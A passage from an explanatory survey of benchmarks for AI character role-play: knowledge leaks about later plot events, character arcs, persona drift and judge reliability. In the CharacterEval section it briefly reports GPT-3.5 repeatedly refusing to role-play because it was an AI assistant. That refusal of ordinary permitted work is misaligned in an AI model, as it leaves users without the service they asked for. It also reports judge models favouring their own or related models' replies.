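| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 5.89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 6.44 |
| – with unrestricted retrieval | 33.5 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 72.0 | 63.8 | 6.55 |
| – with restricted retrieval | 50.0 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 6.47 |
| – with Narrative-Experts | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 6.27 |
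| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 6.26 |
| – with restricted retrieval | 51.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 74.5 | 69.5 | 6.28 |
| – with Narrative-Experts | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 | 82.2 | 6.02 |
| – with both | 95.5 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 6.05 |

Without further help, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo failed more than half of the future questions, even though the prompt told them not to answer such questions or mention later events. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step, showing it four examples or having it revise its own replies raised its score on these questions by at most 2 points. The overall scores have standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 2 points, so the small gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance.

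High past-presence scores mean little on their own. GPT-3.5 scored 91% when the character had been at the event and 33% when it had not, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that nearly always answers as if the character had been there. False premises caused similar trouble for GPT-4 Turbo, which passed 74% of past-only questions with a true premise and 44% of those with a false one.

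The overall score also depends on the mix of question types. A character who denied all knowledge would probably pass all the future and past-absence questions, which make up half the sample, and so beat both GPT-3.5 and Mistral. If the question types had the same proportions as in the full dataset, GPT-4o's 64.5% would be about 69.5%. The scores for each type are therefore more useful than the overall score.

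Retrieval means searching the novels for relevant passages (here up to six) and adding them to the prompt. Unrestricted retrieval made GPT-4 Turbo better at recalling past events but lowered its score on questions about future events from 46.5% to 33.5%, since some passages described events the character shouldn't know about yet. Restricted retrieval, which uses only passages from before the character's moment, avoided this drop. GPT-4 Turbo still failed half of the questions about the future, because it had learned the plot in training.

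### How Narrative-Experts works

Ahn and colleagues' own method, Narrative-Experts, has the model work out what the character can know before it answers in that role. The "experts" are the same model with different prompts.

1. The temporal expert recalls the scene in the question and names its book and chapter. A program compares these with the character's moment. If the scene comes later, the program adds a hint that the question concerns the future and that the character should not answer it.
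2. If the scene is in the past, the spatial expert lists everyone who was there. If the character is not on the list, the program adds a hint that the character should not imply having been present.
3. The model answers in character, with any hints in its prompt.

In the combined version, both experts can use any of the retrieved passages, but the model that plays the character receives only the earlier ones. With this version, GPT-4o's future score rose from 46.0% to 95.5% and its overall score from 64.5% to 87.5%, but each reply takes up to three model calls. GPT-4o's past-presence score fell from 90% to 86% because the experts sometimes assign a past event to the future or leave out somebody who was there.

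GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo mostly had the knowledge they needed to avoid revealing future events, since they could usually identify a scene's place in the story when that was their only task. By contrast, GPT-3.5's temporal expert, with retrieval, recognized 89.5% of the questions about future events, but only 46.0% of the model's replies passed, so it often failed to use a correct hint.

### Ignorance and personality

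Limiting a character to what it knows at a given moment conflicts with the benchmark's other aim, portraying its personality. Narrative-Experts lowered GPT-4o's personality rating from 6.26 to 6.02, and GPT-4 Turbo got its highest rating, 6.55, with unrestricted retrieval, the setting in which it revealed future events most often. Ahn and colleagues suggest this is partly because replies that plead ignorance are dull, but add that the judge seems to give higher ratings to replies that disclose information, whether or not the character should have it.

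If the replies really are duller, the model needs to get better at playing an ignorant character, but if the judge simply gives informative replies higher scores, the ratings are wrong. Human ratings could help settle this, but pairs of crowd workers who rated the personality of the model answers chose the same number only 32% of the time. The effect, a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, is also small compared with the gain in knowledge.

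A related weakness is that the personality description stays the same throughout the story. The judge rates Harry at 11 and at 17 against the same traits, so a reply that is too mature for an 11-year-old could still get the top score.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that a character can become more accurate without becoming dull. Its method, RoleFact, corrects a reply after the model has written it. RoleFact splits the reply into single facts and keeps those that the retrieved parts of the script support. It asks the model several times whether the story supports each remaining fact, and keeps the fact if at least 60% of the answers are yes. The model then rewrites the reply without the rejected facts.

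The team tested RoleFact on interviews with characters from films and plays. When the questions were about particular scenes, where the character should know only what has happened so far, RoleFact cut GPT-3.5's leaks of later events from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. On questions meant to confuse characters with other fictional worlds, the share of supported facts rose from 0.61 to 0.72, while the number of supported facts per reply barely changed (3.8 and 3.7). People rated 200 replies on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average for speaking style went from 5.2 to 5.3. A stricter version, which removed everything the retrieved text didn't support, lowered the style rating to 4.3.

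So the loss of character seems to depend on how much else disappears along with the error. However, RoleFact's second check only tests whether a fact is true in the story as a whole, so Harry's marriage to Ginny would pass whether he is 11 or 37. This gap probably explains some of the remaining leaks. Sadeq and colleagues found that relying more on the model's own memory made replies more informative but also increased leaks of this kind.

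### Catching errors in the question

*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoleKE-Bench, which tests false premises about things a character knows and things it has never heard of. GPT-4o produced the 990 questions by putting each kind of error into each of 495 true memories of Shao and colleagues' nine characters. One question asks Beethoven whether he remembers learning the violin from Karl Amenda, who was his friend, not his teacher. Another asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether his father was Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

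GPT-4o handled 44.2% of the first kind correctly and 52.2% of the second. None of the 21 models averaged above 65% on either kind, and several role-play models did badly. CharacterGLM scored 17.1% and 28.8%. (The paper lists an average of 60.4% on the first kind for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but the model's scores for the four types of memory average only 46.6%.) A wrong name among familiar ones is easy to miss, as with Beethoven's violin teacher. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's internal representations of such questions were very similar to those of the correct versions.

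The low scores for unfamiliar things are partly due to a strict rule that the character must show confusion or curiosity. A reply such as "I don't know about A because A is beyond my era" counts as wrong, which is fair, because nobody can say that something belongs to a later century without knowing about it. But King also failed when he flatly denied being van Rossum's son and named his real father. A person might well respond to such an odd question by correcting the part about his father and ignoring the rest.

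The two kinds of error also have different remedies. For GPT-3.5, retrieval from Wikipedia raised the score on familiar facts from 23.8% to 47.1% but hardly helped with unfamiliar ones. Four worked examples hardly helped with familiar facts but raised the score on unfamiliar ones from 25.3% to 61.4%. In *TimeChara*, four examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events by only half a point, since examples can show a model how a confused person talks without telling it which chapter an event takes place in.

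Zhang and colleagues' own method combines these aids. The model first restates who the character is and recalls related memories, which serve as search terms for Wikipedia. It then lists doubts about the question and answers using examples. This raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy across both kinds of error from 24.5% to 80.1%, though retrieval and examples alone raised it to 73.1%.

### Newer models

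The *TimeChara* scores above all come from models that are long out of date. Two related tests from 2026 give a better idea of current models, although neither includes questions about a character's own future.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) returned to the easier kind of question, about modern inventions and people from outside the character's world. It first asked whether the character knew of one of these, and the correct answer was always no. In a separate conversation, it asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option to decline.

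| Model | Denied knowing of it | Declined to answer about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The newer models declined much more often, but they still answered many questions about things the character had supposedly never heard of. The first column somewhat overstates their ability, because a model that denied everything would score 100%. The second may understate it, because a multiple-choice question looks like an exam, and a model may drop the character to pass it. The same model might do better in open conversation.

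Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models in free conversation with secrets in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A character who doesn't know Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different secret. The measure is the share of replies that use the scene's own secret minus the share that use the twin's, to correct for lucky guesses.

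Eleven open-weight models leaked 67 percentage points when speech was in a foreign language and 72 when it was out of earshot. When asked separately, most of them could correctly state what the character had heard or understood. Among the proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points in the foreign-language scenes, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer before replying.

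The good results may not hold in every application. When Zhang changed the prompt, character description, scene data layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rose from 0 to 21 points in one set of scenes, though GPT-6 Sol and three other models stayed at or below 1. The reliable solution was to give the model only what the character could perceive. A game developer can leave secrets out of the prompt but can't remove a plot that the model learned in training, so a model playing first-year Harry still has to avoid using information from the other six books.

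## Testing change through a story and drift in a long conversation

A model that plays a character consistently should change its portrayal when the story changes the character, but not merely because the conversation is long. A *character arc* is the path by which a character's values, motives or relationships change through a story. Harry Potter at 15, for example, shouldn't behave as he did at 11. *Persona drift* is the gradual loss of the assigned character during a long conversation. If nothing in the story has changed Harry, the model should play him the same way in the hundredth reply as in the first. A model that never changed its portrayal would show no drift but would fail a test of arcs.

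*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the way a character changes through a story. *TimeChara* checks what a character knows at a given moment, but it rates personality against one description for the whole story.

### Extracting an arc from a novel

Each arc in *ARCANE* follows a character along one psychological axis. One of Harry's arcs runs from "punitive justice" in the first book to "empathic forgiveness" in the fifth. Each arc divides the story into phases, usually three or four. Each phase has a range of chapters, a description of the character's state and the events that support that description. Characters have about eight arcs on average, many of them about a relationship with one other person.

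Language models do most of the work, in three steps:

1. A model goes through the novel chapter by chapter in two separate passes. One pass lists events that affected the character, and the other describes the character's state of mind. The model proposes axes from each set of notes.
2. A model compares the two lists. It merges axes that appear in both and decides whether to keep, flag or discard the rest.
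3. Three LLM critics with different literary approaches review each axis. For the books in the test, three people who have read the book also vote, and an axis needs at least two votes.

The readers kept 205 of 223 axes. They rejected one from *The Count of Monte Cristo*, for example, whose description stated that Fernand and Dantès never meet. The vote is weaker evidence than the 92% pass rate suggests, because the readers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. About 86% of the individual votes were favourable, so two people voting at random at that rate would agree 76% of the time, and the readers agreed 77% of the time. Song and colleagues point out that comparing agreement with chance is harsh when nearly all the items are good. That is fair, but it is still unclear whether the readers would have caught many bad axes, especially as they could see the critics' verdicts.

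### One question, several right answers

In the paper's main example, a former bully contacts Harry ten years later and asks for his help. The model responds to the request once for each phase of the arc. Harry should refuse early in the story, hesitate in the middle, and agree late in the story. A model with one fixed version of Harry would give much the same answer each time, so most of its answers would be wrong.

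To write such a question, a model first reduces the axis to a yes-or-no decision whose answer differs between phases. It then writes a scenario, a question and, for each phase, a reference reply made up of an action and a short thought. Another model reads each reply without its label and guesses the phase. If the guess is off by two or more phases, the first model rewrites the reply, and the team drops the reply if the rewrite also fails.

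There are three types of scenario. *In-Scenario* questions use a scene from the book, *In-World* questions use a new situation in the same setting, and *Out-of-World* questions, such as the one about the bully, place the character in a different setting. In one of these, Anna Karenina is at a village harvest supper where two households quarrel over a strip of meadow, and a man whose favour matters to her is watching. In her first phase, she proposes sharing the meadow until the elders can measure it. In her second, when she has an attachment to hide, she lowers her eyes and offers a mild compromise.

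Those two replies differ only subtly, and this problem is common. An automatic check found at least one pair of neighbouring phases with poorly separated references in 39% of all questions and 69% of In-Scenario questions. These questions still count fully towards the scores.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives four scores from 1 to 100:

- APF (action phase-fidelity) measures whether the character acts as in the reference reply for that phase.
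- RPF (reasoning phase-fidelity) measures whether the character has the same reasons. The judge compares what set off the reaction, how the character sees the situation, the goal and the strategy.
- RAE (reasoning-action entailment) measures whether the reasoning in the reference reply could lead to the model's action.
- PTF (phase trajectory fidelity) covers the replies for all phases together. The judge rates whether they match the references, move in the right direction and change in the right pattern.

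Suppose a model playing Harry helps the bully late in the story so that the bully will owe him a favor. The action is right but the reasoning is wrong, so APF should be high and RPF low. If Harry instead sends the bully to someone better able to help, APF may fall, but RAE should stay high because a forgiving person might well do that. If Harry helps in every phase, the model would score well on the last phase but badly on PTF.

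### What supplying the arc adds

The main test has 1,754 questions about 25 characters from five books: *Harry Potter*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. Six models answered them with six kinds of context:

- only the character's name and the current chapter
- summaries of the last five chapters
- six retrieved passages from the book
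- summaries together with passages retrieved by using those summaries as the search query (a method called LifeChoice)
- hints about what the character knows, adapted from *TimeChara*
- the arc up to the current phase, with later phases hidden

The overall score is the average of the four scores across the three types of scenario.

| Model | Name and chapter only | Best context without the arc | With the arc | Gain from the arc |
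|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 2.7 |
| ARCANE-8B | 43.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ARCANE-32B | 49.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 | 8.4 |

The arc helped every model, but the largest gains came from two Qwen3 models that Song and colleagues had fine-tuned for this task on 12 other novels. Ordinary models gained between 2.2 and 4.7 points. In the last stage of training, the fine-tuned models learned to prefer a reply from the right phase to one from a neighbouring phase. Before that stage, the larger model's Don Quixote kept his knightly manner throughout one arc. After it, he dropped that manner in the repentant phase and turned to his family.

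*TimeChara*'s hints changed the overall score by at most 0.7 points compared with giving the model only a name and chapter. This makes sense, because you can't tell from a list of what Harry has witnessed whether he would forgive a bully.

The arc helped most when the book had no scene for the model to copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher with the arc than with the best alternative, by 0.5 points on In-Scenario questions, 5.2 on In-World and 7.7 on Out-of-World. Qwen3-8B did better with retrieved passages than with the arc on In-Scenario questions.

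Two more experiments, with about 120 questions per model, tested which part of the arc matters. In the first, Song and colleagues gave the models the arc of another character from the same book, labelled with the tested character's name. Qwen3-32B and ARCANE-32B did no better than with no arc, so the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

The second experiment cut the arc from about 10,000 characters of text to about 300, leaving only the name of each axis and the number and label of the current phase. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B stayed within 2.6 points of their full-arc results on every measure, while ARCANE-32B lost about half of its gain. An ordinary model therefore seems to need little more than a label such as "punitive justice". This is convenient for developers, but it means much of the benchmark tests whether a model can act out a label, which is easier than inferring from the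 story how a character has changed.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the gain depends on models having memorized famous books. They used two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, with 253 questions about seven characters. The arc again scored highest for all six models, with gains of 3.8 to 12.5 points. In the main test, the gain was smallest for *Harry Potter* and slightly larger for supporting characters than for central ones. These results suggest that the arc helps most when a model has learned least about the book or character. But the models may still have learned about the two Victorian novels in training, since each has over 1,000 downloads a month on Project Gutenberg, about half as many as Franklin's autobiography.

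### Do the arcs and the judge favour certain answers?

The same pipeline produces the arcs and the reference replies, and it bases the replies on the arcs. A model given the arc therefore has a summary of the material behind the references. If the pipeline got Harry wrong, the arc would lead the model to repeat the error and score higher for it. The experiment with swapped arcs doesn't test for this, because another character's arc would fail to match the references whether or not they were accurate.

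The best evidence on this point is a small blind study of Ron Weasley. Three readers read 15 reference replies without seeing the character arc behind them, and a majority judged every reply defensible. However, a question about how Ron would act in another century may have several defensible answers, and the benchmark gives credit for only one per phase of his arc.

The readers also compared replies that Qwen3-32B had written with and without the arc. The version with the arc won 7 of the 11 comparisons that produced a majority, which is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 85%. So readers haven't yet confirmed that the arc makes characters more faithful. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and say a larger study is the main validation still to do.

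A second objection is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash is both the judge and one of the models being tested, so it may favour its own writing. Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 score 300 of the same replies. The table shows the average scores for four combinations of model and context.

| Judge | ARCANE-32B, arc | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, arc | Qwen3-32B, arc | Qwen3-32B, no arc |
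|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2 | 51.9 | 48.7 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 31.8 |

All four judges rank the same models first and last, and all score Qwen3-32B higher with the arc. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored itself 4.6 points above Qwen3-32B, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet scored it slightly below. This is consistent with some self-preference, though Opus also scored DeepSeek higher, by 3.2 points. Self-preference mainly affects comparisons between models. It can't easily explain why the arc helps, because the judge is scoring the same model's writing with and without it.

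The human check of the judge is less convincing. Three annotators reviewed 70 of its decisions, and a majority found 61 of them reasonable. They also rescored 50 replies, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.96. But the annotators had seen the judge's scores first, so they may have stayed close to them.

Another worry is that the judge may give higher scores to first-person answers. The ARCANE models write in the first person, while Qwen3-32B tends to describe the character from outside. If this explained the gap, Qwen3-32B should have improved when told to use the first person. Instead, its score on 150 questions fell from 53.8 to 50.0, compared with 56.7 for ARCANE-32B. In one scene where Dulcinea should stay silent, the instruction led Qwen3-32B to invent a speech for her.

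PTF measures change most directly, but it has problems too. Song and colleagues reversed the order of each model's replies across phases. ARCANE-32B's PTF fell by 23.0 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by only 6.3, from 54.5 to 48.2, even though it had the arc. Song and colleagues infer that DeepSeek's replies differed less from phase to phase. If so, a model can get a PTF in the fifties without showing much development.

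The PTF score also depends on which model is the judge. After further training that rewarded the other three scores, ARCANE-32B gained about 9 points on those scores under each of three judges. Its PTF rose by 5.7 points under DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell by 5.0 and 5.8 under two Qwen judges.

### Updating a character during the story

*ARCANE* takes its arcs from a finished book, but in a game or a long-running chat, the system has to notice changes as they happen. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *stale-state failure*, in which a model reproduces a character's voice but portrays an outdated version of the person. Its example is Chandler Bing from *Friends*, who is afraid of commitment at first but later becomes a devoted husband. A model that has him mock commitment in a scene about his marriage is wrong, even if it sounds just like him.

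The method keeps a written record of the character in four layers that change at different speeds.

| Layer | Contents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, gender, backstory | Name and gender never change, and the backstory can only grow |
| Persona | Personality, speaking style, habits, relationships, occupation | Between episodes, given enough evidence |
| Session | New information, promises and changes of attitude in this scene | During the scene |
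| Moment | Main emotion, its strength and its context | During the scene |

Before each reply, a language model reads the scene so far and fills in the session and moment layers. After each episode, a model proposes changes to the persona, and a program checks them against fixed thresholds. A relationship can change after one very significant event. A change of personality or speaking style needs evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six very significant events. At least 16 episodes must also have passed since the last such change. These requirements stop one odd scene from changing the character's personality or style, but they would miss a sudden conversion like Scrooge's.

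To test the method, Tang and colleagues combined eight existing datasets into LongEvoRoleBench, in which a model writes a character's next line. Four of the datasets follow characters over a long story: *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. GPT-4.1 rates each line from 1 to 5 for consistency with the character's profile and fit with the conversation. A third score measures how close the line is in meaning to the original. These are the averages for the long stories, with Qwen2.5-7B playing the characters.

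| What the model receives | Character | Fit | Closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2.326 | 3.323 | 0.268 |
| Fixed profile, rewritten by a model | 2.989 | 3.474 | 0.275 |
| Layered record, never updated | 2.904 | 3.332 | 0.271 |
| The same, with persona updates between episodes | 2.894 | 3.363 | 0.271 |
| The same, with session and moment layers | 3.004 | 3.697 | 0.314 |

The complete method scored best, but updating the persona between episodes made almost no difference. Scores improved when the model also received notes on the current scene. The results therefore support tracking recent events, but offer little evidence that recording long-term change helps. On the character score, the complete method barely beat a fixed profile. Tang and colleagues' headline improvement of 19.7% on that score compares it with the best outside method they tested, which scored 2.510.

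GPT-4.1 may have missed real differences. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.65 over 200 replies, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. People rated the complete method 0.20 points higher than the fixed profile, but with only ten prompts for each, that difference could easily be chance.

### Losing the character in a long conversation

Researchers measure drift by holding the character's description constant and varying only the length of the conversation. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models this way on eight characters from RoleBench, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation lasted 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. The user's lines came from a fixed list, whereas earlier experiments had two language models talk to each other, which makes it hard to separate the effect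 of length from that of the partner.

The team used two kinds of conversation. In one, an interviewer asked the character about childhood, work and favourite books. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The team ran each conversation twice, changing the order of the questions, so that a few awkward ones near the end could not account for the whole effect.

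The team then cut each conversation at ten points, from the very beginning to the end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. This shows how the preceding conversation affects the answers, and it takes much less work than holding a new conversation for every question.

A judge model also rated the conversations themselves from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character. When the user made ordinary requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the ratings were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Answers to test questions about the character's own life got worse after both kinds of conversation. None of the models had reached its length limit. The longest conversation had about 110,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that model could handle 262,000.

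The paper shows the fall in the ratings only in graphs, but gives a number for a related measure. A program looked for sets of words that distinguish a model playing a character from the same model with no character. Gaston's replies, for instance, used "magnificent", while the plain model's used "As an AI". By the end of the conversations, the program found 41% fewer such sets, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.5% to 45.7%. A character can remain recognizable with fewer distinctive words, so this figure doesn't measure the fall in the quality of the role-play.

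The characters drifted towards the model's ordinary manner. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known profile and towards the answers the model gave without a role. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about drugs with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant." Larger models lost less of the character, but the decline was still significant in the largest ones tested. The models are from 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

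*Persistent Personas?* suggests that the character's description loses influence as the conversation grows, because it appears only once, at the start. The model may also imitate its own earlier replies. Once Gaston has given a few plain recipes that sound like a chatbot's, the model may keep writing him that way.

Song and colleagues cite a second study as evidence that models gradually lose character, but its results don't support the claim. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) studied single texts rather than conversations. They gave models simple personalities, such as "introverted" or "neither extroverted nor introverted", and had them answer interview questions and write essays and social media posts. GPT-4o then scored every sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait in question.

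Scoring by sentence reveals changes that an average would hide. In the paper's example, two essays come from a character who is neither extroverted nor introverted. One describes a steady, ordinary day, while the other swings between delight in company and a longing to be alone. Both average out to neutral. Shin and colleagues measure the swings with

internal consistency = 1 − s/2,

where s is the standard deviation of the sentence scores. If every sentence scores 3, then s is 0 and the consistency is 1. If half score 1 and half score 5, the average is still 3, but s is 2 and the consistency is 0.

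Among answers of 100 to 300 words, longer ones were only slightly less consistent. The correlation between consistency and the number of sentences was −0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The share of sentences that matched the assigned personality did not fall as answers got longer.

The study shows that models portray some characters poorly from the start. When GPT-4o wrote an essay as an open-minded person, 99% of the sentences matched the personality, compared with 26% when it played a close-minded person. Shin and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless pushes them towards socially desirable traits. A low score at round 100 may have been just as low at round 1, so a test of drift has to compare a character's late replies with its early ones.

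This pull towards pleasant behaviour can also make drift look like growth. In *ARCANE*, 124 of the 205 arcs lead from a flawed state to a healthier or wiser one. A model that slips back into its usual helpful manner will tend to forgive the bully, which is the right answer for Harry late in the story. In *Persistent Personas?*, Lestat's description covers his whole development from selfish to compassionate, so a gentler Lestat at round 100 could reflect either that development or the model's return to its usual manner. *ARCANE*'s questions could separate the two if researchers asked them at several points in a long conversation while keeping the character at the same phase of the story. A first-year Harry who refuses to help the bully at round 1 but helps him at round 100 has drifted, because nothing in the story has happened to change his mind.

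## Rating replies to fixed dialogues and giving characters personality tests

A test of drift needs a long conversation with every model. A fixed-dialogue test takes less work. Each model is given the same part of a stored conversation and writes the character's next line, which a judge then rates. Because all the models respond to the same words, none gets an easier conversation partner than another.

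*CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,785 conversations involving 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. GPT-4 extracted two-person exchanges, stopping when a third person joined in, and human annotators removed the bad ones. The conversations average about nine turns. The benchmark has 13 metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Conversational ability | Fluency, coherence, consistency with earlier replies |
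| Character consistency | Showing knowledge, accuracy of knowledge, avoiding hallucination, behaviour, speaking style |
| Attractiveness | Human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression, empathy |
| Personality | Match with the character's known type on a questionnaire |

"Behaviour" here means the actions, expressions and tone that a reply describes in brackets, such as "(scoffs)". Only the second and fourth groups concern fidelity to the character. The third covers what users might enjoy, which can conflict with fidelity, since a cold character played well should score badly on empathy. Separate scores at least show this conflict, but a rating prompt in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a benchmark for judges, uses one score for seven qualities, from character consistency to safety.

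### CharacterRM

To train a judge, Tu and colleagues had 12 people rate replies from different models on a five-point scale. They fine-tuned an open Chinese model, Baichuan2-13B, on the ratings and called the result CharacterRM. The table shows how closely CharacterRM's scores and GPT-4's correlate with people's ratings of the same replies. GPT-4 was given one, two or three examples, and only its best result is shown.

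| Metric | CharacterRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.879 | 0.305 |
| Variety of expression | 0.765 | 0.301 |
| Speaking style | 0.472 | 0.563 |
| Empathy | 0.385 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy of knowledge | 0.336 | 0.239 |
| All twelve rated metrics | 0.631 | 0.385 |

CharacterRM is much better overall, but most of its advantage comes from a few metrics. It does best on behaviour, perhaps because a judge can easily see whether a reply contains bracketed actions. Its knowledge-accuracy scores account for only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings.

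The test may also overstate how well CharacterRM performs. Tu and colleagues split the data by reply, not by conversation, so CharacterRM could have been trained on one line of a conversation and tested on the next. Its training data certainly included the characters in the test.

Which model ranks first depends on the judge. CharacterRM put BC-NPC-Turbo, a role-play model from the company that made Baichuan2, first in all three groups it rated, and placed GPT-4 sixth of 15 for character consistency. As the judge, GPT-4 ranked itself first for character consistency and BC-NPC-Turbo fifth. Each judge favoured itself or a related model, though CharacterRM's ranking deserves more weight because it agrees better with human judgments.

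### Drawing out one trait at a time

Most replies reveal little about a character. In an example from *CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user says, "You must have sacrificed a lot," and the character answers that it was all worth it. This shows the character's view of sacrifice, but a judge cannot use it to rate the character's memory or knowledge of history. Tu and colleagues dealt with this problem by rating each reply on only some of the metrics, which avoids meaningless scores but wastes much of the data.

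CharacterBench instead ends each stored conversation with a question written to draw out the quality under test. Its 11 dimensions fall into two classes. Human-likeness, engagement and the two moral dimensions are "dense", meaning that suitable evidence appears in every reply, so the question needs no particular target. The other seven are "sparse". For these, a person or a language model first picks a target from the profile or the conversation, then writes a question about it:

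- To test memory, the user asks about something mentioned earlier in the conversation.
- To test facts, the model gets a short profile of a celebrity and a question whose answer is in a longer profile that it cannot see.
- To test the limits of knowledge, the user asks a character from 17th-century England about computers.
- To test behaviour, some items replace the character's usual habits with one of 130 new ones, so the model has to follow the profile instead of its memory of the character.

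The dataset has 22,859 replies, written by seven models playing 3,956 characters. The characters include fictional people, celebrities, therapists, animals and users' invented friends. Two annotators rated each reply, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. This method is efficient, but its questions are less natural. A model that stays in character when asked directly about computers may still mention one unprompted.

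Zhou and colleagues trained their own judge, CharacterJudge, from the small model Qwen2-7B. It rates each reply ten times and takes the most common score. They also tested how much a judge improves when it is told the target, for example that the character lives in the 17th century. These are the average correlations with human ratings.

| Judge | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterJudge | 0.68 | 0.64 |
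| CharacterJudge without the target | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GLM-4 with the target | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4 without the target | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with the target | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 without the target | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Training helps, but CharacterJudge loses most of its lead when it isn't given the target. On memory in Chinese, its correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.32, well below the 0.54 that GLM-4 achieves without special training. As with *TimeChara*'s labels, a judge does much better when it is told what to look for.

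CharacterJudge was as accurate on characters missing from its training data as on those included, which answers the doubt that Ahn and colleagues raised about trained judges. However, the same seven models wrote the replies in both the training and test data, so the result doesn't show how accurately the judge would rate a newer model with a different style.

### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

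GPT-3.5 came last in all three rated groups on CharacterEval, partly because it repeatedly refused to role-play on the grounds that it was an AI assistant. On the Chinese half of CharacterBench, however, it scored 3.66 out of 5, slightly above all four specialized role-play models. A different prompt or model version might alone explain the difference, so it is hard to interpret the low CharacterEval score as a lack of skill.

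Zhou and colleagues compared the benchmarks with human opinion. Ten annotators each talked with two characters on ten models, for at least 20 turns, and rated the models. CharacterBench's ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' ranking, compared with 0.21 for CharacterEval. CharacterEval was made only from fiction, so non-fictional characters are a harsh test for it, and its correlation for them was −0.34. However, its correlation for fictional characters was also low, at 0.19. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, so CharacterBench's lead is uncertain.

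### Conversations the model did not write

In a fixed dialogue, someone else has written all the character's earlier lines. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CPO* that this can bias the score, because the model responds to a history it would not have produced.

Using fixed dialogues could raise or lower a model's score. In CharacterEval, the earlier lines come from the original novel or script, so the model replies after several good examples of the character's voice. In a real conversation, the character's earlier lines would be the model's own, including any lapses. CharacterBench takes many of its conversations from chats with other models, so a strong model may have to continue a weak portrayal and may lose marks for contradicting a claim it would not have made.

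A fixed dialogue also ends with the model's reply, so if the character asks the user a question or starts a quarrel, the benchmark cannot test what the model would do next. Ye and colleagues avoid both problems by having each model hold its own conversation with a simulated user.

Some evidence suggests that the stored history isn't the whole problem. Tu and colleagues found that three of the four models they examined got worse later in the conversations. The models' own bad replies can't have caused this, since the history contained none of them. The human ranking for CharacterBench is also reassuring, because annotators who had live conversations with the models ranked them in roughly the same order as the fixed dialogues produced.

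### Interviewing the character

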